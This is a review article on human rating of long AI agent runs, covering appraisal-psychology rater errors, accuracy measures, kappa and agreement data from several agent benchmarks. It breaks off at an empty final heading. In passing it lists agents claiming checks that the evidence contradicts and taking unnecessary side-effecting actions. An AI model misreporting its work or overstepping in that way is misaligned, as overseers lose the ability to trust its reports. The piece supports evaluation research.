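# Rater errors in human evaluation of long agentic AI trajectories

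## How people rate agent runs, and what appraisal research studies

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the agent's reasoning, actions, tool results and final answer in order. People read and rate trajectories, and developers use the ratings to train agents, test them and decide how far to trust them. Industrial psychologists have spent about a century studying performance appraisal, a similar task in which a supervisor rates an employee's work. They have described a number of rater errors, which are patterns in ratings that come from the rather than the work being rated. Few experiments have looked for the same errors in people who rate agents, so it is unclear which of the findings apply to them.

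A 223-step run described in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work. A team of cooperating agents planned a three-day trip for one traveller, from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale, on a budget of $1,200. At step 72 a search returned lodging prices. The lodging agent mistook the nightly prices for two-night totals, and from step 73 it recorded five candidates with this error, including the eventual choice at $317. A planning agent allocated the money that seemed to be left. A checking agent approved the budget and later repeated the misreading when it rechecked the lodging. Near the end, the managing agent corrected the allowance for food and activities from $357 to $257 but left the lodging at $317. Flights cost $596 and two nights of lodging actually cost $634, so the trip was $30 over budget before food and activities.

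Twenty-two computer science graduate students rated the runs in this collection, all of which had failed. For each run, a rater had to name the responsible agent, identify the root-cause step (the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which was never repaired) and write a rationale based on the record. In this run, the root-cause step is step 73. To find it, a rater has to know that the prices are per night, which the search result doesn't state, and must not be reassured by two approvals and a visible repair. The automatic evaluator failed the plan on other grounds and never ran the budget test, so it didn't catch this error.

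Finding the faulty step is only one of the jobs that developers give to human raters:

- Comparing two runs of the same task and picking the better one. Developers use such choices to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' preferences and then scores the agent during its training.
- Scoring one run on several qualities. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), six experts recorded whether a web-browsing agent succeeded, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it went round in circles.
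- Marking good and bad steps. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) marked bad actions inside successful runs and good actions inside failed ones, since a run can reach its goal in spite of poor steps.
- Auditing runs after deployment, usually by reading a sample of what the agent did for real users.

Code can do some of this work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which code can check. People rate runs when code can't determine whether the agent succeeded, or when someone wants to know how it reached the outcome.

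### The stages of rating

Until the late 1970s, appraisal researchers mostly tried to build better rating forms and to train raters out of their errors. The National Research Council, in *Pay for Performance* (1991), describes what happened next: several researchers argued that the hunt for errors had reached diminishing returns, and that the field should study how a rater processes information about an employee. DeNisi (1996), in *A cognitive approach to performance appraisal*, reports more than 30 experiments of this kind. Models differ in how finely they cut the process. Ahmad and Spicer (2002), in *A Study of the Cognitive Processing Models Used in the Appraisal System*, use six stages, the last of them the decision itself. Brown, in the textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, uses five, which apply to the travel run like this:

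1. Observe. The rater attends to some of the behaviour and misses the rest. Step 73 either gets a proper look or scrolls past.
2. Encode. The rater turns what they saw into a category, such as "routine note-taking" or "careless with prices".
3. Store. The category, perhaps with some of the detail, stays in memory.
4. Retrieve. When the time comes to judge, the rater brings some of it back.
5. Integrate. The rater weighs what came back and settles on a score.

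Recency error, which gives late events more weight than they deserve, seems to arise mainly at retrieval, because recent events are easier to recall than older ones. It could also arise at integration, if the rater keeps a running opinion and adjusts it too much after each new event. Salience error, which gives vivid events more weight than quiet ones of equal importance, plausibly begins at observation, because vivid events attract more attention. It can then continue when the rater weighs the events.

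Halo error means letting a general impression, or one quality, influence the ratings of other qualities. The National Research Council cites research suggesting that supervisors turn behaviour into judgements about traits and remember those judgements. When a form asks about specific behaviour, they may then reconstruct it from a judgement such as "she's reliable". This version of halo depends on memory. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reports a distinction from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson between weak and strong halo. In the weak form, a general impression fills in what is missing or ambiguous. In the strong form, it changes the rating of a quality even though the rater has all the information needed to judge that quality separately. A full record should help with the weak form, but there is no obvious reason for it to help with the strong one.

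All of these placements come from theory and from studies of people rating people. An agent's trajectory stays on the screen, and the rater can reread any step as often as they like. Storage and retrieval should then matter less, so errors of memory may shrink, while errors of attention and integration remain. One laboratory study suggests the improvement may be modest. *Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988) varied the interval between watching a performance and rating it. After two days, raters were worse at ordering the people they had watched and made larger halo errors, but most of the other measures hardly changed. However, a two-day delay is a much milder test of memory than an annual review.

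Raters who can reread a run may not do so. Raters of the *LongRCA Bench* runs typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each, and the mean run had 156 steps, which allows 12 to 15 seconds a step for a single pass. The shortest software-engineering log in the collection has about 117,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words, which would take more than an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Unless raters spent far longer than usual on the software-engineering runs, they must have searched the logs and skipped parts. Zhang and colleagues gave them AI-written summaries of activity to help them navigate, so an AI model influenced what they looked at, though they had to base every label on the original record.

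### What accuracy means

Rating accuracy is how close a rater's scores come to a trusted reference score. In appraisal experiments, the reference usually comes from experts with better viewing conditions. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors in the Judgment of Human Performance* (Borman, 1977), fourteen experts rated people on videotape and agreed very closely (a median correlation of .97). Borman then scored 146 students' ratings against the averages of the experts' ratings.

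Builders of agent benchmarks do much the same. For *OSReward* (2026), three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. These reference labels can also be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs from *AgentRewardBench* and judged 8 to be false positives. In one, the task called for a desktop screenshot, but the agent had found a mobile one.

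Scoring "close to the reference" involves several different abilities. Cronbach's *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954) studied how well one person predicts another's answers to a questionnaire, and showed that the squared error of these predictions splits exactly into four parts. His 1955 article on the same analysis became the standard source in appraisal research. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two raters score two runs from 1 to 7 on the result and on the agent's restraint (keeping clear of side effects).

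| | Run 1, result | Run 1, restraint | Run 2, result | Run 2, restraint | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Elevation is whether the rater's overall mean is right. A's is one point too low and B's is exact. Differential elevation is whether the rater scores the runs correctly relative to each other, averaged over qualities. In the reference, run 1 is two points ahead, and both raters match this. Stereotype accuracy is whether the rater scores the qualities correctly relative to each other, averaged over runs. In the reference, the runs are equally good on result and on restraint, and both raters match this too. Differential accuracy is what remains, namely whether the rater correctly identifies which run is strong on which quality. A does, but B attributes the difference between the runs to restraint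 when it was in the result.

In symbols, let d be a rater's score minus the reference score for one run on one quality. Then:

average of d² = (overall mean of d)² + average over runs of (run mean of d − overall mean)² + average over qualities of (quality mean of d − overall mean)² + average of (whatever is left of d)²

For A this comes to 1, all of it elevation. For B it comes to 4, all of it differential accuracy.

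Which part matters depends on how the ratings are used. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, ties differential elevation to choosing whom to promote, stereotype accuracy to deciding what training a group needs, and differential accuracy to giving one person useful feedback. Applying this to agents is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Someone who only wants to pick the better of the two runs can rely on either rater. With a fixed pass mark, A could fail runs that deserve to pass by scoring too severely. A developer who used B's scores to repair the agent would work on the wrong fault.

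### Why a rater without errors can still be wrong

A conventional check for rater errors would pass Rater B and flag Rater A for severity, even though A is much closer to the truth. B's mean is at the midpoint of the scale, so B shows no leniency or severity (a general tendency to score high or low). B's four scores have the same spread as the reference scores. B also separates the two qualities within each run by as much as the reference does, so B shows no halo.

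The measures also give conflicting results. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of calculating halo and three of calculating leniency or severity. They also summarised a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form produced less halo when it was measured by the correlations between qualities, but the other produced less when it was measured by the spread of each person's scores across qualities. The measures of leniency conflicted in the same way.

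One problem is that each index reflects both the rater and the people rated. A high average may mean a lenient rater or a good group of employees, and scores that move together may reflect halo or a person who is good at everything ("true halo"). A narrow spread of scores can also be appropriate. Cronbach's algebra implies that a rater whose scores correlate at r with the true scores minimises squared error by spreading them only r times as widely as the true scores. A rater who can barely tell the runs apart should therefore rate them nearly alike, but a check for "range restriction" would count that as a fault.

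Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, pooled 10 studies with 1,096 raters and correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was .05. Even the 90th percentile of the correlations, after statistical corrections, averaged only .11, and they advised against using error measures as indirect signs of accuracy. Low values on the error measures are therefore poor evidence that a set of ratings is accurate. Halo and recency effects can still be real, but showing them takes an experiment that compares ratings with a reference score, or that changes one thing in the material and checks whether the ratings change.

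### Agreement and kappa

When no reference exists, people usually rely on agreement between raters. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. It equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level. Suppose two raters each pass 90 runs out of 100 and agree on 90. Expected chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about .44. If each had passed only 50 runs, the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of .80. Kappas from collections with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare.

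Researchers also use kappa to compare an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's work) with people. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, kappa between the AI judge and the human labels was lower in all three settings for how an agent had worked than for whether it had succeeded.

Agreement has the same weakness as the error measures, because raters can make the same mistake. Two people who both trust the checking agent in the travel run could agree perfectly on the wrong step. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) shows that agreement on yes-or-no ratings can give either a direct estimate of their accuracy or only an upper bound, depending on how the ratings are produced.

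### How an agent differs from an employee

The most obvious difference between rating an agent run and appraising an employee is how complete the record is. A supervisor sees only a fraction of an employee's year and remembers only some of that, whereas the log of a run holds nearly everything the agent did. The log may still lack information a rater needs to judge the run, as the pricing rule shows.

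Someone rating an agent run also has no relationship with the agent to protect. Brown's causes of leniency include supervisors liking the person they rate, wanting to be liked, and wanting peace at work. These motives have little influence on someone reading a log. Other pressures might affect the rating, such as being paid per rating, which gives the rater a reason to hurry.

Laboratory studies of appraisal are a closer match to rating agent runs, on both counts, than office appraisals are. Most of the accuracy studies that Dickinson reviewed used tapes of four to eight people, rated on six to twelve qualities, with no working relationship at stake. But those studies lack the length and volume of agent-run rating. Labelling and checking the runs for *OSReward* took roughly 800 human hours. A rater who reads run after run has far more chances to tire, or to judge one run by comparison with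 the last, than a manager who has a dozen appraisals to write.

The most important difference between agents and people may be in the mistakes they make. Raters assume that certain qualities go together, and Tallarigo reviews evidence that ratings made from memory shift towards those assumptions. This can help when rating people, because competence in one part of a job often goes with competence in another, so a general impression is informative. But raters learned those assumptions from people, and it is far from clear that neatness in an agent predicts what it predicts in a colleague. An agent can keep orderly notes, check its budget twice, correct its own arithmetic and still get the price of a room wrong by half.

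## How far reviewers of long trajectories agree

Two people who read the same agent run usually agree on whether it succeeded, but they agree much less often on which step made it fail. The fullest figures on the failed step come from *LongRCA Bench*, which includes the Florida trip. In the main stage, one student rated 747 of the runs, two rated 286 and three rated 8, so Zhang and colleagues could compare 310 pairs of ratings on 294 runs. Each rater worked alone and had the task, the complete record and the automatic evaluator's verdict. The two raters in a pair blamed the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%.

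### How far apart the chosen steps were

Most of these disagreements may be near misses. In the travel run, for example, the reference label is step 73, the first of the five wrongly priced candidates, but the property that ended up in the plan is at step 74. A rater who picked step 74 would have found the right mistake but would still count as disagreeing.

Such cases are uncommon. For each row, the table gives the percentage of pairs at each distance between the two chosen steps.

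| | Pairs | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 apart | More than 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed the same agent | 205 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 24.4 |
| Blamed different agents | 105 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 18.1 | 64.8 |
| All pairs | 310 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 38.1 |

Of the 185 pairs that disagreed on the step, 31 chose steps within five of each other, and 118 chose steps more than 20 apart. Counting steps within five of each other as a match would raise agreement from 40% to only 50%. So most raters who disagreed had probably blamed different events, and often different agents. In the travel run, one rater might blame the lodging agent for misreading the prices, while another blames the managing agent, well over a hundred steps later, for correcting the food budget but not the lodging. Of the pairs that blamed the same agent, a quarter still chose steps more than 20 apart.

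Raters agree more about the agent than about the step partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. Someone who always named the most commonly blamed role in each of the five task sources would match the final labels on about 40% of the runs, so chance could explain a good part of the 66% agreement on agents. With about 150 steps to choose from, two people picking at random would almost never choose the same one, so the 40% agreement on steps, though low, is far better than chance.

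How much this disagreement matters depends on what the labels are for. Zhang and colleagues scored six AI methods for finding root causes against these 294 runs. They repeated the scoring 10,000 times, each time drawing one rater's label at random for every run, and their own method found the most root-cause steps every time. Labels this noisy can evidently still show which method is best, at least if the raters' mistakes don't favour one of the methods. A developer who repairs an agent based on one rater's diagnosis is in a worse position, because a second rater would more often than not have picked a different step.

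### Judging success

For *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator judged one agent's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. The two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of the runs, before correcting for chance agreement. If each had judged a third of the runs successful, the kappa, which makes that correction, would be about .76.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, report kappa directly. Ten graduate students judged runs in which agents operated desktop applications, marking each item on a task-specific list as pass or fail. A run counted as complete only if it passed every item. A second student independently judged 30% of the runs from three of the agents:

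| Agent | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | .88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | .77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | .86 |

The agent with the highest raw agreement doesn't have the highest kappa. Chance agreement, calculated from those two measures, is about 90% for OpenCUA-72B, presumably because it nearly always failed, but only about 53% for EvoCUA-32B. The EvoCUA-32B runs are therefore the most informative of the three agents' runs, and the students disagreed on roughly one in nine of them.

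### Finding and classifying errors

Some annotation schemes fall between these two questions, requiring raters to say what went wrong but not which error caused the failure.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It compares harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Two annotators independently reviewed 100 runs and labeled each with whichever of six kinds of error applied, such as calling a tool wrongly or claiming a check that the visible evidence contradicts. They chose exactly the same set of labels for 97 runs. This was easier than finding a root cause because the annotators could see the final scores, didn't have to single out a step, and reviewed fairly short runs, with an average of about 16 requests to the model across the whole benchmark. They could also leave a run without any error label, as happened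 with 55% of the 6,864 runs in the full annotated collection, but chance matches on unlabeled runs would not produce 97% agreement.

Four annotators with experience of debugging logs did more detailed work for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each of 148 records and marked the location, category, evidence and impact of every error they found. Deshpande and colleagues measured agreement on a separate set of 63 records and describe it as high. Raters can check many of the errors without reading the whole record. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the 841 errors. In one case, an agent told not to print more than 500 characters printed the entire output of a tool, and a rater needs only the instruction and that step to see the mistake.

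Agreement was much lower in a pilot study in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), although the rules were strict. After practising on other runs, three annotators inspected all 1,373 steps of 50 failed runs. To call a step faulty, they had to cite something specific that it contradicted, such as a task constraint, an earlier observation or another claim in the same step. A remark like "the agent seems off-track" didn't count. Kappa for these judgments was .538. The annotators then judged whether the agent later repaired each error, whether later steps relied on it, or whether it had no effect. Kappa for this was only .378.

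For their main collection, Qi and colleagues asked three annotators per run to find the root-cause step, and then to classify the error in two ways. The kappas were:

| Label | Customer service (mean 29 steps) | Software engineering (mean 120 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause step | .91 | .67 |
| Phase (planning, reasoning, action, observation or checking) | .73 | .42 |
| What the error contradicted (the task, the earlier record or the same step) | .41 | .38 |

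Annotators here agreed better on the root-cause step than on the type of error, and much better than the *LongRCA Bench* raters did, which looks like a serious exception to the pattern. But before labelling, they saw root-cause suggestions from three AI models and details of which tests or requirements the run had failed. Both are reasons to discount the result. Shared suggestions can produce agreement by themselves.

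The other reason affects only the software-engineering runs. Annotators labelled 110 of them, but Qi and colleagues calculated kappa only on the 86 where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. In those 86 runs, 66.7% of annotator pairs agreed. No pairs agreed in the 24 excluded runs, so the agreement rate across all 110 is 52%, which is closer to the 40% in *LongRCA Bench*. The 66.7% also implies that all three annotators agreed on about half of the 86 runs, or about 43 of the original 110.

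The customer-service figure of .91 is harder to discount. The runs are short, and each agent works under a written policy that annotators can check steps against. Perhaps finding the root cause of a failure in a short run isn't very hard when annotators have the failure details and three suggestions.

### Why blame is harder to agree on

A rater can often judge success by comparing the state at the end of the run with the request. If the screenshots were inconclusive, the *AgentRewardBench* annotators could look at the website environment. They might still disagree about what the request meant, but they didn't need to know how the agent reached the final state.

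To find the root cause, a rater has to notice the errors, check whether the agent later repaired each one, and decide whether the run would have succeeded without it. Under the definition that Qi and colleagues use, a step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have turned failure into success. Annotators judge this from the record, without rerunning the agent. The pilot suggests that raters already disagree about which errors occurred and whether the agent repaired them, before they consider whether the run would have succeeded.

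The evidence for a causal link can also appear long after the cause. Hu and colleagues labelled 619 failures and found that the median error became apparent 17 steps after the root-cause step. Of the 602 that became apparent within the record, 60% did so only at the final step. A rater who sees the failure at the end has to work backwards through the steps in between to find its cause.

A direct test of this explanation would have the same people judge, for the same runs, both whether the agent succeeded and which step was to blame if it failed. Hu and colleagues had annotators mark both completion and root-cause steps, but they report agreement only for completion. The comparison between success and blame therefore relies mostly on different studies, with different runs and raters, so other explanations are possible.

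### Unclear definitions, several causes and unequal skill

Raters may have understood "root cause" differently, although Zhang and colleagues had detailed rules for identifying it. For example, if one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out, the root cause is the instruction. They also ran a calibration stage on 100 other runs, which changed how raters searched the record and noted their evidence, but not the definition. Agreement on the exact step was 24.7% in that stage and 40.3% afterwards. Because the runs were different, this isn't a clean test of calibration as training, but it suggests that some of the early disagreement came from how raters searched rather than from the wording. Even with the rules, raters still have to judge what counts as "decisive", so some doubt remains.

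A failed run may also have more than one real cause. In the pilot by Qi and colleagues, the 50 runs contained 381 errors, 50 of which were designated as root causes. Of the other 331, the agents repaired 205, 22 had no effect, and 104 persisted to the end. That is about two persisting errors per run in addition to the designated root cause.

One of their customer-service cases shows how this can divide raters. A customer wanted to change a flight booking and, if possible, upgrade to business class for under $200. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class on every flight in a booking. From step 33, it repeatedly tried payment methods that couldn't work, then handed the customer to a human. The human label is step 25, because the plan was impossible however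 the customer paid. But a rater could instead have chosen step 13, which was a real and earlier mistake, or step 33, where the agent visibly got stuck.

If this is typical, some of the disagreement in *LongRCA Bench* comes from raters who each identify a real fault but differ about which one caused the failure, and that isn't error in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues mention another benchmark, MP-Bench, that accepts several plausible steps for one failure. To estimate how much of the disagreement is of this kind, researchers could ask each rater to list every step they would accept as the cause, then check whether the other rater's choice is on the list.

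The remaining possible explanation is rater skill, which could explain part of the gap in agreement between studies. The *AgentRewardBench* annotators did research on web agents and the *TRAIL* annotators were used to reading logs, whereas students rated the *LongRCA Bench* runs and the *TRAJDEBUG* pilot. But skill doesn't explain why the same pool of annotators agreed much less on the type of an error than on its location. Equal skill doesn't guarantee agreement either, at least for AI. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own method three times on the same 30 runs, any two passes chose the same step in only 50% to 57% of them. To separate skill from ambiguity among people, researchers need to compare each rater with a known answer, as user studies of error finding do.

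### Whether the mistaken labels fall late

Low agreement shows that at least some labels are unreliable, but not whether recency, halo or salience is responsible. High agreement doesn't rule out these errors. If one of the AI-written summaries that guided the *LongRCA Bench* raters omitted an important step, two raters could easily both miss that step and agree on a later one. Averaging their labels wouldn't remove this shared error either.

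Recency error should pull raters towards steps after the true root cause, so it should show up in the step labels. Zhang and colleagues report how far apart the raters' labels were, but not whether mistaken raters tended to choose steps that were too late. Qi and colleagues show that root-cause steps often fall in the middle or later part of a run, but they attribute this to the tasks, in which agents gather information before committing to anything. These are also the labels that annotators agreed on, so they don't show whether individual raters erred towards later steps.

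*LongRCA Bench* gives the direction of errors, too early or too late, only for the AI method. On 41 runs where the root cause was an instruction from one agent to another, 40% of the method's usable answers were too late, and the average answer was 24 steps late. People might also tend to answer too late, but that alone would not show that they give late events too much weight. If the root cause is at step 30 of a 150-step run, a rater who guesses at random will pick a later step about 80% of the time.

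## Do late events weigh too much?

Late events sometimes weigh too much in people's judgements (recency), but early events do so about as often (primacy). In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed 76 experiments on the order of information and found primacy in 36, recency in 35 and neither in 5, according to *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009). For agent runs, it matters which conditions produce which effect. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by moving the same mistake from the start of a run to the end and asking people to rate both versions.

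### Appraisal experiments

The usual argument for recency is based on memory. In *Recency Effect*, Dickey and Pearson apply it to students who rate a course at the end of term.

*Influence of measurement type and the moment of occurrence of low performance* (Rosales, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2021) describes an experiment by Steiner and Rain (1989) that fits this argument. Raters watched several segments of one person's work, either in a single session or over consecutive days. Poor work at the end affected the ratings only when the segments were spread over several days. The description is inconsistent on whether good work at the end affected the single-session ratings. Early segments had no special influence in either condition.

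Delay also mattered in *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (Murphy and colleagues, 1986). Murphy and colleagues showed 183 people three videotaped lectures. The first was average, and the other two were either both good or both poor. Some people rated the lectures immediately and others after a delay. Among those who waited, people who had seen the good later lectures rated the average one higher than people who had seen the poor ones. Murphy and colleagues suggest that raters recall behaviour that fits their general impression, and that later performance changes this impression.

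This error is slightly different from giving the ending too much weight in an overall score, because the later lectures changed what raters thought of the earlier one. Someone who scored the planning stage of an agent run from memory, after watching the agent fail, could make the same mistake. Rereading the planning steps should protect against it.

Earlier performance can also push a rating the other way. In one experiment in *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance*, 82 people watched three lectures by the same lecturer. An average final lecture got higher ratings when it followed two poor ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

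Recency doesn't require a long delay. In *Order Effects in Personnel Decision-Making*, Highhouse and Gallo (1997) trained 117 students as raters and showed them a job candidate in two role-play exercises, one done well and one done badly. Some students rated the candidate after each exercise and others only at the end. The second exercise had more influence in both groups. Highhouse and Gallo also found contrast effects, which may have contributed, since a poor exercise probably looks worse right after a good one. The second exercise was half of what the students saw, so it is a poor stand-in for the last few steps of a long run. The students also had no incentive to be accurate, which Highhouse and Gallo considered the study's main limitation.

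Rosales and colleagues expected late events to weigh most in their own experiment, but found that early events did. They gave 146 students a written account of an office worker's week, with three adequate days and two poor ones, which came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Students then rated how well the worker did the job on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.7 when the poor days came first, and 5.4 when they came in the middle or at the end.

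The students in this experiment read written descriptions, which are closer to an agent log than a videotaped lecture is. But there were only five short descriptions, read and rated within about an hour, and they are far easier to take in than 150 steps of tool calls.

The experiment also shows that an order effect can make ratings more accurate. Three experts gave the worker 3.5 for helpfulness and other behaviour outside the formal job. Students who read about the poor days first gave an average of 4.4, and those who read about them last gave 4.9. Nearly all the students were too generous, but reading about the poor days first offset some of this.

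### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain why order effects go in both directions. A person holds a current opinion, which serves as an anchor, and adjusts it when new evidence arrives. For judgements of degree, such as how well an agent worked, a simple version of the rule is:

S_new = S_old + w(s − S_old)

Here S_old is the current opinion, s is the value of the new piece of evidence, and w is how far the person moves towards it.

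Suppose a run has ten equally important segments, nine good (scored 1) and one bad (scored 0). A rater starts at 0.5 and, after each segment, moves a fraction w = 0.3 of the way toward that segment's score. If the bad segment comes last, the rating reaches 0.98 and then falls to about 0.69. If it comes first, the rating falls to 0.35 and then recovers to about 0.97. The mean segment score is 0.9 in both cases. The last segment here has about 25 times as much weight as the first.

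A rater who updates after each segment can still weight all segments equally. If the rater gives the first segment full weight, then moves halfway towards the second, a third of the way towards the third and so on, the result is the mean of the segments, whatever their order. Recency arises when w, the fraction moved, shrinks more slowly than this, and primacy when it shrinks faster. To give every step equal weight, a rater who has read 149 steps should move only 1/150 of the way towards the next one.

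The model works differently when a person waits until the end to form one judgement. The first piece of evidence becomes the anchor, and the person adjusts it once, toward the average of everything else. In the same example, nine segments remain after the first, so the right adjustment is nine tenths of the way to their average. A rater who adjusted by only six tenths would end at 0.60 if the bad segment came first and 0.93 if it came last. Adjusting too little gives the first segment too much weight, which is called primacy.

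People asked for one rating at the end may still update their judgement as they go. Hogarth and Einhorn thought this would happen when the evidence was complex, because it is too hard to hold it all in mind for a single judgement. They also thought that a long series pushes people towards primacy, which means giving early items more weight, because people tire and each new item is a smaller share of the evidence seen so far. The table gives their model's predictions for mixed good and bad evidence, with the number of experiments that found each effect. A short series has 2 to 12 items and a long one has at least 17.

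| Evidence | Rating given | Prediction | Primacy | Recency | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | Once, at the end | Primacy | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| Short, simple | After each item | Recency | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Short, complex | Once, at the end | Recency | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Short, complex | After each item | Recency | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Long, simple | Once, at the end | Towards primacy | 12 | 2 | 0 |
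| Long, simple | After each item | Towards primacy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, complex | Once, at the end | Towards primacy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, complex | After each item | Towards primacy | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Agent runs belong in the bottom two rows, which contain only six experiments. Two showed primacy, three showed recency and one showed neither. The model doesn't give a firm prediction here either, because complexity makes step-by-step updating more likely while length makes primacy more likely.

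The counts are also not an independent test, since Hogarth and Einhorn used these experiments to develop the model. Later experiments give it some support:

- *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was mixed, and more of it when the good and bad items were further apart in value. Training designed to help people understand the task didn't remove the effect.
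- Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, applied the model to auditing. As Smith describes their results, recency appeared with mixed evidence and disappeared when all of it pointed the same way.
- Smith showed players of ultimate frisbee the same clips of another player, ordered either from successes to failures or the other way round. Those who gave one rating at the end showed primacy, as the model predicts for simple material. Rating after each clip removed the effect, although the model predicts that it should have produced recency.

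Smith's other experiments suggest that careful or experienced raters can still show order effects. Primacy appeared regardless of the viewers' experience, and making them accountable for their ratings didn't remove it. It appeared only in viewers who scored high on a measure of how much they like to think hard. An earlier study had instead found primacy in people who scored low.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one item. Greenlees and colleagues found primacy with eight clips of a footballer, but suggested that each clip might contain three parts, which would make the series long (24 items) rather than short (8). Hogarth and Einhorn also acknowledged that they found it hard to separate simple evidence from complex. Researchers can therefore make the model fit many results after the fact by changing how they count items or classify evidence. An agent run could be 150 items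 if the rater reacts to every step, or five if the rater thinks in terms of subtasks.

### Peaks, endings and length

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes one of the experiments behind the rule. People watched short, plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously and gave an overall rating at the end. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted the overall rating well, and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

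Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results. Peak and end together correlated at .58 with overall evaluations, while the effect of duration was close to zero. But the plain average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well. An experience with a good peak and a good ending usually has a good average too, so the high correlation doesn't show that people gave the ending disproportionate weight. Tully and Meyvis (2016), whom Alaybek and colleagues cite, argued that people don't inherently overweight endings.

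Results from everyday experience also differ. *Which Moments Matter?* (2026) found that a rule combining the worst moment with the end best predicted remembered satisfaction with real public transport trips. The same paper cites a 2019 study in which an average weighted by duration did better than the peak-end rule.

The rule describes how people remember their own pleasure and discomfort. Someone who checks an agent's log is judging work and may have no strong feelings about it. The rule seems more relevant to users who rate an agent after working with it for an hour, because their rating partly reflects how the hour felt.

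Duration neglect could matter for both groups. If raters judge by the best or worst moment and the ending, they may give similar scores to two agents that complete a task equally well, even if one takes 50 steps and the other takes 200, most of them wasted. A separate question about efficiency would help, like the one in *AgentRewardBench* about whether the agent repeated actions without making progress.

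### Order within a batch

Contests show another kind of order effect, in which a performer's place in the sequence changes the score. *Save the last dance for me* (2005) analysed the Eurovision Song Contest, where juries have either scored every song at the end or scored each one straight after its performance. Later performers got higher scores under both procedures. Scores also rose with later positions in World and European figure skating contests, where judges scored each skater straight after the performance. Immediate scoring therefore doesn't remove the effect, and forgetting alone doesn't explain it.

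One possible explanation is that judges have to calibrate how they turn what they see into a score, as *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) proposes. A judge who doesn't yet know how good the others are might reasonably avoid the top and bottom of the scale. This would lower the scores of strong early performers and raise those of weak ones.

The order of runs in a batch could affect how people rate agents. If every rater saw one agent's runs in the morning and another's in the afternoon, the second agent's scores could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its work. Shuffling the runs separately for each rater would prevent a systematic advantage, although individual scores would still contain the error from order. A few practice runs might let raters settle on how to use the scale before their scores count.

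*AgentLens* (2026) tested an AI judge for a similar bias. The judge compared two coding agents side by side, then compared them again with their positions swapped. If position has no effect, the two scores should be equal in size and opposite in sign, so their sum should be zero. Half the sum, the part due to order, was small in both sets of comparisons, so the order of the agents in the prompt seems to have had little effect. The test didn't measure whether the judge gives too much weight to the end of each run.

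### Conversations with AI systems

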